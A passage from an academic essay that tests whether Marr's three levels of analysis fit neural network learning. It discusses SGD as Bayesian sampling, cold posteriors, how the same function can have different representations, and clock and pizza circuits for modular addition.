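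Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD behaves like a Bayesian sampler "to first order" and that the parameter-function map is the main source of inductive bias. Their experiment supports the first claim better than the second. They could compare only functions common enough to appear in the samples, and they conjecture that the result extends to rarer functions. Their approximation of the posterior also assumes infinite width, so they did not compare SGD with the posterior of the network they trained.

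The agreement was also easier to achieve than the number 10³⁰ suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were roughly independent. Suppose a learner always labels 98 of the images correctly and mislabels the other two with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. It then returns one of four functions, with probabilities 0.56, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.06. Any other learner that independently mislabels the same two images with the same probabilities will return the same functions equally often, even if it has no connection to a posterior. The close match in the experiment could therefore mostly reflect agreement about which images are hard. That is still evidence of a shared inductive bias, but it is much less specific than agreement about 10³⁰ separate probabilities.

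Mingard and colleagues also sampled ten million functions from the tangent kernel theory, which describes gradient descent on infinitely wide networks with infinitely small steps. Only 65.8 percent of the SGD runs returned a function that appeared in those samples. In this test, the posterior predicted the results of SGD better than an idealized version of SGD did. Mingard and colleagues suspected that the infinitely small steps caused the mismatch. If so, a detail of the algorithm, its finite step size, made SGD's results more like the posterior's.

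### Cold posteriors

A year before the journal version of that work appeared, another group had found that the posterior can predict considerably worse than SGD. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, used a form of Langevin training to sample the weights of two networks, one for the CIFAR-10 photographs and one for film reviews. They averaged the predictions of many samples, as Bayesian theory recommends, and varied the temperature T in

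p(w) ∝ [likelihood × prior]^(1/T)

The true posterior has T = 1. Setting T to 0.1 is like counting every training example ten times and dividing the variance of a normal prior by ten. In the model with two weights, this leaves the mean of the prediction at 0.98 and reduces the variance from 0.80 to 0.08.

At T = 1, both networks predicted worse than the same networks trained with SGD. Cooling the posterior by lowering T below 1 helped a great deal. The photograph classifier improved once T was below about 0.1, and even at T = 0.0001 it predicted better than a single network trained with SGD. The film review classifier predicted best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

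This is evidence against the claim that SGD returns samples from the true posterior. If it did, averaging the predictions of many posterior samples should do at least as well as a typical SGD network on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. For example, if two networks give the right answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their average loss is 0.40, but the loss of their averaged prediction is 0.36. In the experiments, the averaged prediction did worse than SGD, so SGD must have been sampling from another distribution, unless the posterior sampling was inaccurate. Wenzel and colleagues tested their sampler with two new diagnostics and found it accurate. On artificial data generated from the prior, it also agreed with a slower standard method, and T = 1 was the best temperature. This suggests that the posterior predicts badly on real data because the prior or the likelihood is wrong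 for those data.

Others have since disputed how general the cold posterior effect is. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), which used a sampler that needs more computation, the same two kinds of network outperformed SGD at T = 1. The film review network even beat an average of 50 separately trained networks. The effect disappeared when the researchers turned off data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) found that any one of the three factors in its title was enough to produce the effect. According to *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), the effect occurs only if the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning it follows the training data too loosely.

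These replies defend Bayesian prediction well, but they don't show that SGD carries it out. A posterior that predicts better than an average of 50 SGD networks also seems to differ from the distribution SGD samples from. The two sides disagree about which method predicts better, but both found that the two perform differently.

The gap may be compatible with the close match that Mingard and colleagues found, because the experiments used different posteriors. For the usual classification loss, Mingard and colleagues gave zero probability to any function that made an error on the training data, which they describe as a "low temperature" version of that loss. Wenzel and colleagues' posterior at T = 1 also includes networks that fit less well. A supporter of the posterior account therefore has to say which temperature applies to training. If they choose whichever temperature best matches SGD,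 the optimizer determines the posterior, much as the step sizes did in the two-weight model.

### Noise from small batches

It would be convenient if SGD's own noise, which comes from its small batches, set the temperature. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, estimated its scale as

g ≈ learning rate × number of training examples / batch size

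With a learning rate of 1, a thousand images and batches of 30, the noise scale g is about 33, and doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves it unchanged. Smith and Le argued that the noise drives SGD toward broad valleys, which also have more posterior probability. Too much noise stops SGD from settling in deep valleys, so there should be a best amount of noise. In their experiments, the batch size that gave the highest test accuracy was proportional to the learning rate over a hundredfold range. But they acknowledged that batch noise is stronger in some directions than others and changes with the weights, unlike the noise in Langevin training.

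In *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026) show that the usual Langevin approximation can fail even for a single weight θ. In their example, each batch has a loss with a random slope at zero and a random curvature. Suppose the average curvature is 1, the variance of the slope is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5. If the curvature has a variance of 2, the Langevin approximation predicts that the variance of θ will settle at 0.5, but under SGD it settles at 1. If the curvature has a variance of 3.5, the approximation predicts that the variance of θ will settle at 2, but under SGD it keeps growing by about 12 percent at every step. The approximation leaves out a term that depends on the square of the average slope. This term becomes negligible as the learning rate goes to zero, but not at the learning rates people use.

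A more basic problem arises in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Ignashin and colleagues predict that the weights keep wandering in these directions, with a variance that grows in proportion to the number of steps, and they observed this in vision and language models. If the weights never settle, they have no long-run distribution to compare with a posterior. Weight decay might fix this by giving every direction some curvature, but as in the model with two weights, weak weight decay could take far longer to act than any real training run lasts.

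Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, take a position between treating SGD as a posterior sampler and giving up the comparison. They model the later part of training as diffusion through a porous material. In ordinary diffusion, the typical distance from the start grows as the square root of time, but in their experiments the weights of trained networks eventually spread more slowly. In their model, the distance grows as t^(d/(2λ)), where t is time, the learning coefficient λ measures how much of the space around a solution has low loss, and d measures how much of that space SGD can reach. If λ is 5 and d is 4, the weights move about 16 units from the start in 1,000 units of time, compared with 32 in ordinary diffusion.

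Hennick and De Baerdemacker find that, within a region where λ is roughly constant, SGD settles into a distribution proportional to exp(−γ × loss/D), where γ is now a constant friction and D measures how easily the weights move. This is like a posterior whose temperature varies between regions. If D is half as large in one region as in another, differences in loss have twice the effect there. SGD therefore concentrates in certain areas more than the Bayesian posterior does, because it cannot easily reach the rest. In their view, this explains why Mingard and colleagues found a close relationship between SGD and the posterior.

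The derivation assumes large batches, a late stage of training and a distribution that settles locally. Ignashin and colleagues deny that it settles in nearly flat directions. The formula also contains no prior. To get from the distribution of SGD to a posterior, Hennick and De Baerdemacker correct for D and then multiply by a prior, and their result holds for any prior. The posterior account needs SGD to carry out inference with the particular prior that the parameter-function map supplies, and a result that holds for any prior cannot show this.

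## Representation accounts and the line between algorithm and implementation

The posterior and dynamics accounts can predict which function training produces without describing the inside of the trained network. The representation account relies on the network's features and circuits. The proposal puts this account at the implementational level, although Marr put representation at the algorithmic level, one level higher.

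### Features in the middle, neurons at the bottom

Circuits seem to belong at the implementational level because they consist of neurons and weights, which look like the parts of a machine. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who want AI researchers to borrow methods from neuroscience, put them there. One of their examples is a language model that completes sentences grammatically. At the computational level, the claim is that the model can do this. At the algorithmic level, a claim might be that the model finds the subject, works out whether it is singular or plural, and picks the verb to match. At the implementational level, the claim would be that a certain set of neurons encodes the subject's number.

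The algorithmic claim in this example already involves a feature, the subject's number. If two neurons trade places, along with all their connections, a statement about which neurons encode the number may become false, but the model still represents the number and uses it in the same way. A typical representation account covers both what the model represents and which neurons encode it, so it spans the algorithmic and implementation levels.

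*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* places more of this research at the middle level. It divides the field into semantic interpretation, which studies what a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation, which studies what operations the network performs on those representations. It argues that without interpretation, Marr's levels apply to a trained network only trivially. Someone could call the hidden values the representations and call the forward pass (the arithmetic that leads from input to output) the algorithm. In the mango network, the representation of a soft green mango would then be the hidden values (0.575, 0), which the network multiplies by two more weights before adding the results. Any mango network, good or bad, does the same with different numbers. An interpretation adds that the first value stands for softness and the second for color.

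The argument is convincing, but it applies to the implementation level too. An engineer who says that a gear in a cash register holds the tens digit has also interpreted the gear. So the need for interpretation does not show which level a claim belongs to.

Interpretations can also be wrong. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from a network's hidden values, and treat success as a sign that the network represents the property. But a powerful probe may succeed because it has learned to compute the property itself. In an extreme example from *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, the probe is a language model that learns to write captions from the hidden values of a fixed image network.

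Ku and colleagues think neural networks blur the line between the algorithmic and implementational levels. This is partly because an artificial neuron is a number in a computer program, while the physical machine is a set of chips. Hamrick and Mohamed allow an implementation to be either physical or in software, so neurons can belong to the implementational level. But software can also describe an algorithm, so their definition doesn't separate the two levels.

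### The same function with different hidden vectors

The function a network computes does not determine its features and circuits, as a network with two hidden units shows. If it did, the representation account would add little to the posterior account. Suppose two inputs to this network produce the hidden vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the output is the sum of the two hidden values, which gives 2 and 0. The two vectors are at right angles, so their cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two vectors are, is 0.

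Now multiply the hidden layer by

G = diag(10, 0.1)

This multiplies every weight into the first unit by ten and divides every weight into the second unit by ten. The hidden vectors become (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1), and their cosine similarity is (100 − 0.01)/(100 + 0.01), or about 0.9998. If the output weights change from (1, 1) to (0.1, 10), the outputs are still 2 and 0, and the network computes the same function as before. A researcher who relied on cosines would conclude that the first network treats the two inputs as unrelated and the second treats them as almost identical.

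G does not obviously change the algorithm. Both networks compute the same two quantities and combine them, but they represent the quantities in different units. A linear probe trained separately on each network would do equally well on both, because it could undo the change of units, but a probe trained only on the first network would fail on the second.

In a linear network, any invertible matrix can replace G. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived every setting of the weights that minimizes the training error of a two-layer linear network. Many of these settings allow almost any hidden representation. For a task in which the network had to link items to their positions in a hierarchy, they found a solution in which the items' hidden vectors formed the shape of an elephant.

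They also tried this on a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units, trained to recognize handwritten digits. They changed the weights until the hidden values for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while keeping every predicted label on the training set the same. So the predicted labels for those images do not determine how the network represents them.

### What narrows the choice

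Trained networks do not usually have representations like the elephant, so something must favor more orderly ones. Braun and colleagues considered several possible reasons and found that, in their linear networks, resistance to noise in the weights favors some representations over others. Good performance on new data and resistance to noise in the inputs do not, because both depend only on the network's function, which G leaves unchanged.

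In the example, if the two inputs have length 1 and are at right angles, adding random noise with variance 0.001 to every weight produces an average squared error of about 0.004 in the original network and 0.200 in the rescaled one. A third network, which gives the second input the hidden vector (0, 0) and keeps the output weights (1, 1), computes the same function and has an error of about 0.003 under the same noise. Its error is slightly lower than the original's because it doesn't represent a difference that has no effect on the output.

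Braun and colleagues proved that, in linear networks with suitably scaled weight noise, all the most robust solutions have the same pattern of similarities between hidden vectors. The training data determine this pattern, and the solutions differ only by rotations and reflections of the hidden vectors. For nonlinear networks, they have only experiments. In these, networks trained from small weights withstood weight noise better than modified versions with rescaled neurons, extra unused neurons or duplicated neurons, although duplication did less harm because the noise partly averaged out.

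Minimizing the total of squared weights has a similar effect, because the solutions with the smallest total also have a fixed pattern of similarities. In the example, the total is 6 for the original network, about 300 for the rescaled one and 4 for the third, which is the lowest possible. Weight decay would therefore favor the third network, as would a posterior over weights with a normal prior. A posterior over functions cannot distinguish the three networks, because they all compute the same function. The representation account therefore needs more than the function to explain why one set of features forms and not another, and the dynamics account can supply some of what is missing.

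### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition is a good task for studying this, because the right function is known exactly and researchers have reverse-engineered many networks trained on it. Addition modulo 113 means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on 30 percent of the possible pairs of numbers. It got almost all the other pairs right, but only long after it had fitted the training set.

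Their analysis found that the network places each number on a circle, as on a clock face, and turns addition into rotation:

1. It represents a and b by the cosines and sines of the angles wₖa and wₖb, where wₖ = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. It combines these values to get the cosine and sine of wₖ(a + b).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.
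4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies.

The last step matters because a single frequency barely distinguishes some wrong answers from the right one. At frequency 14, moving eight places along the number line goes almost once around the circle, so an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. The network used mainly the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by 8 scores about 1.4.

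The evidence for this algorithm is unusually strong. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95 percent of the variance in the network's output scores, and replacing the scores with that sum lowered the test loss. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five key frequencies, the network did no better than chance. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved its performance.

This description is clearly at Marr's algorithmic level, since it specifies a representation and a procedure that uses it. The choice of frequencies is roughly like the choice of base in written arithmetic. The same steps would work with frequency 15 in place of 14, just as column addition works in binary.

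### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks can solve the same task in another way. They called the method described by Nanda and colleagues the clock, because it adds angles. To add two angles from their cosines and sines, a network has to multiply values from different inputs, which attention can help it do. Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was constant, and concluded that the second used a method they called the pizza.

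The pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 2 + 3 and 11 + 6 both give 5. Measured clockwise from 12 o'clock, the midpoint of 2 and 3 lies at 75 degrees and the midpoint of 11 and 6 lies opposite, at 255 degrees. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center, so the network only has to find the line. It can ignore which side of the center the midpoint is on by taking absolute values, which are easy to build from the usual nonlinear units.

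The method has a weakness when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other. Its score for an answer is

|cos(wₖ(a − b)/2)| × cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the center, which is 0.97 for 2 + 3, 0.26 for 11 + 6, and zero for 1 + 7, where the midpoint is the center and so lies on every line. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. Networks compensate by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, which worked modulo 59, it got 32.8 percent of the sums right, compared with 91.4 percent with three circles.

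Both networks get every sum right when left intact. If a posterior account defines a function by its labels alone, the two networks compute the same function, so the account cannot predict which method a network will use. If the function also includes the scores, the networks compute different functions, because only the pizza network's scores depend on the distance between a and b. The boundary between "what" and "how" therefore depends partly on which outputs the definition of the function includes.

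Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and found that the learned algorithm changed fairly sharply from pizza to clock as attention increased. In wider networks, the change occurred at a higher attention strength. This suggests that the architecture affects which algorithm a network learns, even when both algorithms give perfect answers.

### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later disputed that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* treats them as two versions of one strategy, which it compares to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that a number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13, each of which narrows the possibilities. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10.

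Networks do something similar but less exact. Frequency 14 in the earlier example narrows the answer to numbers a few steps of 8 apart, and other frequencies rule out most of these. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in several architectures with one to four layers. They also showed that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. However, networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding (an adjustable vector for each number) learn every available frequency, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding such an embedding or another layer changes this.

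In an appendix, they describe the common strategy as a solution at Marr's computational level. That level seems too high, because it covers what is computed, here addition modulo n, and why. Narrowing down the answer with several frequencies is a way of doing the addition. A calculator that adds the numbers and subtracts n when necessary computes the same function in a different way. The strategy is better described as an abstract algorithm that leaves some steps unspecified.

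In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) conclude that the clock does not occur naturally in practice. They compared 703 trained networks and also examined a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. In both published networks, they grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency. Two directions accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in each group's values, and the points formed the same flat disk, as the pizza method predicts.

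Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues give strong evidence that the two architectures form very similar first-layer representations. Their conclusion about the clock rests on more assumptions. Their theorem treats each first-layer neuron as the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b, so it leaves out the multiplication that the clock requires. But Nanda and colleagues fitted most neurons in their transformer with formulas that include such products. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a network that forms a doughnut-shaped surface instead of a disk when it receives the two numbers side by side rather than added together. They count this as the same family of representations because a linear projection turns the doughnut into the disk.

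This disagreement shows how hard it can be to identify an algorithm. The function alone could not settle the question, as the elephant example suggests, but here both groups had every weight of the same published networks and still described them differently. They disagree partly about measurements, such as how strongly a clock network's values depend on the distance between a and b, and partly about how much detail the word "algorithm" should cover. Zhong and colleagues count the clock and the pizza as two algorithms, while McCracken and colleagues count them as two ways to implement one. Marr and Poggio's four-level scheme might suit such cases better, because it has a level for mechanisms where a circuit could go.

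### The same algorithm in more or fewer neurons

Some differences between networks are easier to place. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, kept the Fourier method (addition by means of waves) and changed how many neurons carried it out. They measured this with an effective neuron count,

(a₁ + a₂ + …)² / (a₁² + a₂² + …)

where each a is the overall size of one neuron's outgoing weights. Four neurons with sizes 1, 1, 0 and 0 have an effective count of 2, and four equal neurons have a count of 4.

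In a layer of 256 neurons trained with Adam, the effective count was about 154, and about 84 neurons were nearly unused. Sager and colleagues then rescaled the slopes so that every neuron in the layer received a learning signal of the same size. The count rose to about 254, while test accuracy fell from 99.8 to 97.6 percent. In their checks, they found the same Fourier method in both cases. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, the rescaling raised the count from 332 to 2,046.

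The number of neurons a network uses is plausibly an implementational detail, because changing it can leave the representation and the steps the same. But networks that spread the work over more neurons were more robust when Sager and colleagues deleted neurons at random. The more concentrated networks later learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using previously unused neurons. A claim about implementation can therefore predict behavior that a description of the algorithm alone does not.

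The starting weights also affect which frequencies a network uses. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied networks with one hidden layer in which each neuron ends up with a single frequency. For a simplified version of training, they proved that frequencies compete within each neuron. A frequency has an advantage if it starts out strong and if its waves in the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are already well aligned. The winning frequency grows exponentially faster than the others. This result links the dynamics account to a representation and to the neurons that carry it.

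The result does not cover every way of training a neuron. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a neuron trained on its own does not always settle on one frequency. An explanation of single-frequency neurons therefore has to include the conditions of training as well as the task.

### What a network has to remember

A task can also restrict representations directly when a network has to remember something. A recurrent network with no access to earlier inputs carries only its hidden state from one step to the next. Suppose a seller has three crates, in which 90, 50 and 10 percent of the mangoes are good. A blue sign means all of today's mangoes come from the 50 percent crate. A red sign means they all come from either the best crate or the worst, with equal odds.

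After either sign, the first mango has a 50 percent chance of being good. If it is good, the chance that the next mango is good stays at 50 percent after a blue sign but rises to 82 percent after a red sign. This is because Bayes' rule now gives the best crate a probability of 90 percent, and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A network that predicts both cases correctly must have had different hidden states after the two signs, even though its first prediction was the same.

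The probabilities of the three crates add up to 1, so each state of belief is a point in a triangle. The blue sign corresponds to one corner and the red sign to the middle of the opposite side, and every mango moves the point according to Bayes' rule. Bayesian theory therefore predicts which histories an ideal network has to distinguish and which it can safely merge. For example, it can merge a good mango followed by a bad one with the same two mangoes in the opposite order.

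The theory does not predict the distances between hidden states. Rescaling the units would stretch the triangle, but adjusting the other weights to compensate would keep every prediction the same. If researchers fitted a linear map to the hidden states to find the triangle, a good fit would show that the beliefs are present, but not whether the triangle is stretched.

A good fit would also support a different Bayesian claim from the one in the posterior account. The probabilities here are for crates, given the mangoes a trained network has seen so far, whereas in the posterior account they are for functions, given the training data. A network could update its probabilities for crates perfectly even if its training was nothing like Bayesian inference.

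### Whether networks converge on the same representations

Many researchers hope that independently trained networks develop similar internal structures, an idea known as the universality hypothesis. If it is true, analyzing one network should help them understand others. Simon and colleagues cite common representations across models as one reason to expect a scientific theory of deep learning. McCracken and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed: some studies find that representations in vision and language models become more alike as the models grow, while others find different mechanisms even for simple mathematical tasks.

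Studies of modular addition provide evidence for both sides. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes a two-dimensional circle as a robust finding across many studies of the task. Other arrangements would also work, and a well-known theory of classifiers predicts one with 58 dimensions for addition modulo 59. But in the main experiments of Zhong and colleagues, only about a third of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings by a strict criterion. For networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12 percent. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a more complicated curve.

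The standard ways of comparing representations make the dispute harder to resolve. One method uses linear regression to predict one network's hidden values from another's. In simulations by Braun and colleagues, the scores depended mainly on how much irrelevant information the networks kept and less on whether they computed the same function. The hidden values of a network that keeps extra information can predict those of a simpler one well, even if the two have learned different tasks, but prediction in the other direction works badly. Comparing patterns of similarity has a related problem, because it is reliable only when something in training, such as pressure toward small weights, has fixed the pattern.

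Two large models could therefore have similar representations because they perform similar tasks or because they were trained in similar ways. Braun and colleagues suggest that a shared pressure toward robust weights may explain some of the convergence. Sager and colleagues separate the two possibilities for one small task. When they changed the learning rule, the networks still used the Fourier method but with a different number of neurons, so the networks converged on an algorithm but not on an implementation.

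## Where the analogy breaks for trained networks

Marr's cash register is one machine with one job, so what it computes, how it does so and which parts it uses are three questions about the same thing. Training a neural network involves two systems, the learning process L and the trained network N:

w = L(S, w₀)

score = N(w, x)

Training and the trained network are two different systems. Training turns the data and starting weights into final weights, and the network uses those final weights to process an input. Each system has its own computational, algorithmic and implementational levels, as do a cash register and the factory that builds it. Gears belong to the register's implementational level, while the factory's consists of workers and tools. The proposal to put the three accounts of learning at Marr's three levels mixes up the two systems, because the posterior and dynamics accounts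 are about training, while features and circuits are mostly parts of the trained network.

### Six places for three accounts

| Level | Learning process | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Which function training returns, and why it should return that one (posterior account) | Which function from inputs to scores the network computes, and why that suits the task |
| Algorithmic | The update rule and the path through the weights (dynamics account) | Features and the steps that use them (most of the representation account) |
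| Implementational | The software and chips that carry out the updates | The neurons and weights that encode the features (the rest of the representation account) |

The proposal takes its top two levels from the left column and its bottom level from the right. To implement gradient descent, features would have to carry it out. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, defines a program as implementing an algorithm if its steps correspond to the algorithm's steps and have the same effects on the data. Every step of gradient descent changes the weights. A trained network's weights stay fixed when it scores a mango, so its features don't implement the procedure that produced them.

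The posterior and dynamics accounts can both predict how often training produces each function, so their predictions can conflict. A claim about the features of a finished network seldom conflicts directly with either account, because it describes a different system rather than the same system at a lower level.

A defender of the proposal could reply that the learning process runs the network at every step. In the mango network, the slope for the first softness weight depends on the second, so a partly formed feature affects its own rate of growth. This is a good reason to put some representation accounts in the left column, such as the proof that frequencies compete within a neuron during training on modular addition. But they would go in the middle row, not the bottom row with whatever does the arithmetic, because the features are quantities that the update rule uses and changes.

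Marr's "why" also has a different answer for each column. *The non-redundant contributions of Marr's three levels of analysis* (Bechtel and Shagrir, 2015) says that the computational perspective explains how a mechanism functions in its broader environment. A mango network's environment is a market stall, while a learning process has to handle all the datasets people might give it. A process that returned "softness" regardless of the data would produce an excellent network for a stall where only softness mattered, and useless networks almost everywhere else.

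### Why published placements disagree

Some papers seem to disagree about what belongs at each level only because they apply the levels to different systems. For DQN, a program that plays Atari games, Hamrick and Mohamed put Q-learning at the algorithmic level and the network's architecture and optimizer at the implementational level. Q-learning supplies the value the network should predict for a move. If a move earns 1 point, the best next move is worth 5, and the value of that later move is discounted by a factor of 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The optimizer then adjusts the weights to bring the prediction closer to 5.5.

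The optimizer is one way to implement Q-learning when the question is how DQN learns to play, but it is the algorithm when the question is how a network reduces its error. The dynamics account can therefore belong at the algorithmic level even though Hamrick and Mohamed put the optimizer one level lower.

Hamrick and Mohamed place the same network at different levels depending on which system they analyze. DQN uses a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image. When they analyze DQN as a whole, this network is an implementation detail. When they analyze the vision system by itself, its goal is to turn images into a compact description that stays the same when objects shift position. Convolution is then a procedure for reaching that goal, and the choice between one graphics chip and several is the implementation.

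Ku and colleagues combine the two columns. They put the training objective at the computational level, although it is the standard for judging what the learning process returns. They put circuits, which are parts of the trained network, at the implementational level. The combination is useful for their purpose of predicting how language models behave. They compare it to biology, where the pressures on a species help explain its traits. But an evolutionary pressure acts on the process that produces birds, and biologists still have to find out what any particular bird does.

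Other differences are real disagreements. Griffiths and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the paper by Ku and colleagues, put the processes and representations inside neural networks at the algorithmic level rather than the implementational one. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) puts neural networks at an additional level, computational architecture, which sits between the algorithm and the physical technology and covers processors, memory and how they are organized. On this view, brain cells or chips are the technology that implements the network. These researchers disagree about whether describing a network's units and connections already describes a procedure. The disagreement doesn't come from considering different systems, since all of them are discussing working networks.

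### Learning as a level of its own

Poggio (2012), a former collaborator of Marr's, proposed a different way to fit learning into the scheme. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, he called the absence of learning from *Vision* a surprising omission and placed it above computation. From top to bottom, his revised levels are evolution, learning and development, computation, algorithms, and hardware and circuits. He argued that a description of how a system learns, including the assumptions it starts with, may be deeper and more useful than the details of what it learns. Engineers who know how to train a machine to recognize objects can build one without understanding how it recognizes them.

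Two colleagues objected, and Poggio printed their remarks at the end of his report. Keith Nishihara thought it more useful to give learning three levels of its own: the mathematics of learning, particular learning algorithms, and the brain mechanisms that carry them out. He placed these beside three levels for a vision module. The result is essentially the grid above, with a brain in place of a neural network. Joel Leibo asked whether evolution was just another learning algorithm, in which case Poggio's top two levels would be two answers to the same algorithmic question. He also doubted that anyone could completely describe a complex system at a "learning" level.

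Leibo's second objection seems decisive if a level is meant to be a way of describing one system. Unlike a full account of how a register adds, a full account of the factory that made it does not describe the register. Poggio conceded that organizing the levels differently might be more logical. He wanted his list to reflect what scientists now accept as understanding, and he was right that many would accept a good theory of learning as an explanation of the result.

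His list also shows that learning selects the computation, which Nishihara's separate columns leave out. The designer of a cash register chose addition because it suits shops. The usual explanation for why a trained network computes one function and not another is that training produced it. This explains where the function came from, but Marr also wanted to know why it is the right one for the job. Poggio himself thought deep networks were "likely to be just a distraction". He quoted Marr's complaint from 1975 that neural net theories had not settled which functions people wanted the nets to implement, or why.

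### The training objective and the learned function

The training objective does not answer Marr's complaint, although Ku and colleagues start from it because people write it themselves and so understand it well. A network can do perfectly on the objective and still compute something its designers did not intend. For example, the functions "softness" and "softness minus color" both have zero loss on the one training mango, but they disagree about every fruit that isn't green. Griffiths and colleagues give another example, with strings of symbols. A learner who hears that "1,2 -> 3" is valid might guess that "3,4 -> 5" is also valid because it continues along the number line, or that "3,4 -> 3" is because it ends in the same symbol.

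With more training data, fewer functions fit, but it can still be unclear which function to compare a network with. Ku and colleagues describe tests in which GPT-4, a language model from 2023, estimated the probabilities of related events. The probability that something happens and the probability that it doesn't should add up to 1, but GPT-4's answers often broke rules of this kind, in ways similar to people's answers. These are errors if GPT-4 should reason correctly, but some of them may be successes if it should predict what people write. Researchers therefore have to choose a computational theory before they can count the errors.

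Later training can also change one part of the function without changing another. When researchers asked GPT-4 directly whether women are poor managers, it answered cautiously and advised against stereotypes. When they asked it to match words with the names Julia and Ben, it often paired "home" and "wedding" with Julia and "management" and "salary" with Ben. Someone who knew only that its developers had trained it to avoid expressing bias might have predicted the first result but probably not the second.

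*Letting structure emerge* (McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues, 2010) argues that psychologists have made the same mistake about people. In one experiment, an infant of eight to ten months watches an adult hide a toy under the right-hand lid and then retrieves it. After several rounds, the adult hides the toy under the left-hand lid, and after a short delay the infant still reaches to the right. The traditional explanation is that the infant doesn't yet believe that objects exist independently of its own actions. But infants also make this error when there is no toy, and the error can disappear if the experimenter changes the infant's posture between rounds. McClelland and colleagues prefer a model of reaching in which memories of earlier reaches compete with what the infant has just seen. If they are right, a theory of how infants should infer where objects are would address the wrong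 problem.

One reply is to keep the objective in the left column and look for separate evidence about the right column. This works very well for modular addition, because researchers can check every possible sum. For most tasks they can check only some inputs, and must decide how close a match is good enough. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, notes that an adding machine that fails only on enormous numbers is still an adder for most purposes, while one that fails above 7 probably is not. By this standard, "counts letters" was a poor description of GPT-4, whose accuracy depended heavily on whether the answer was 30 or 29.

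Ku and colleagues treat mismatches as clues to what happens at other levels. They also note that a wrong answer may reflect the wording of the question rather than a missing ability. Both points are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to refute. McClelland and colleagues complain, as does *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, that theorists can leave awkward facts to algorithmic theories nobody has developed yet. This defense works only if someone then develops the algorithmic theory and it predicts the errors.

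### Whether there is an algorithm in between

Marr's scheme calls for a procedure that links the function a network computes to its weights. A trained network may have no tidy procedure of this kind, even if researchers know which function it computes. McClelland and colleagues compare the mind to an ants' nest, which can have passages leading from deep underground to 7.5 meters above ground. The ants carry grains of dirt outside when certain gases build up, and the passages form as a by-product. An architect could draw an accurate plan of the nest, but the ants don't follow one when they build it.

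In a more detailed example, a tidy theory of the English past tense has a rule that turns "bake" into "baked" and a separate list of exceptions such as "took". The models that McClelland and colleagues favor have no such rule or list, since a single set of connections produces both kinds of verb. They also argue that a network is never limited to one structure, because its weights can approximate a blend of several. A theory built on a rule or a list would then describe such a network only roughly. Ku and colleagues concede part of this, saying that explanations of neural networks may cross the line between algorithm and implementation.

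Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, reach a similar conclusion by considering how briefly a network can be described. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define an image classifier and its training, but the trained network has millions of weights. Three rules are enough to avoid losing at tic-tac-toe, the game that Marr's Tinkertoy computer played, but nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well. At the time, researchers could not easily compress classifiers trained on a large collection of photographs below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not understand the compressed versions either.

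Lillicrap and Kording think that no compact description of a trained network could itself do a task that relies on knowledge of the world, because the world is complicated. For example, someone who knows about balloons knows that they are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, and no general principle implies these facts.

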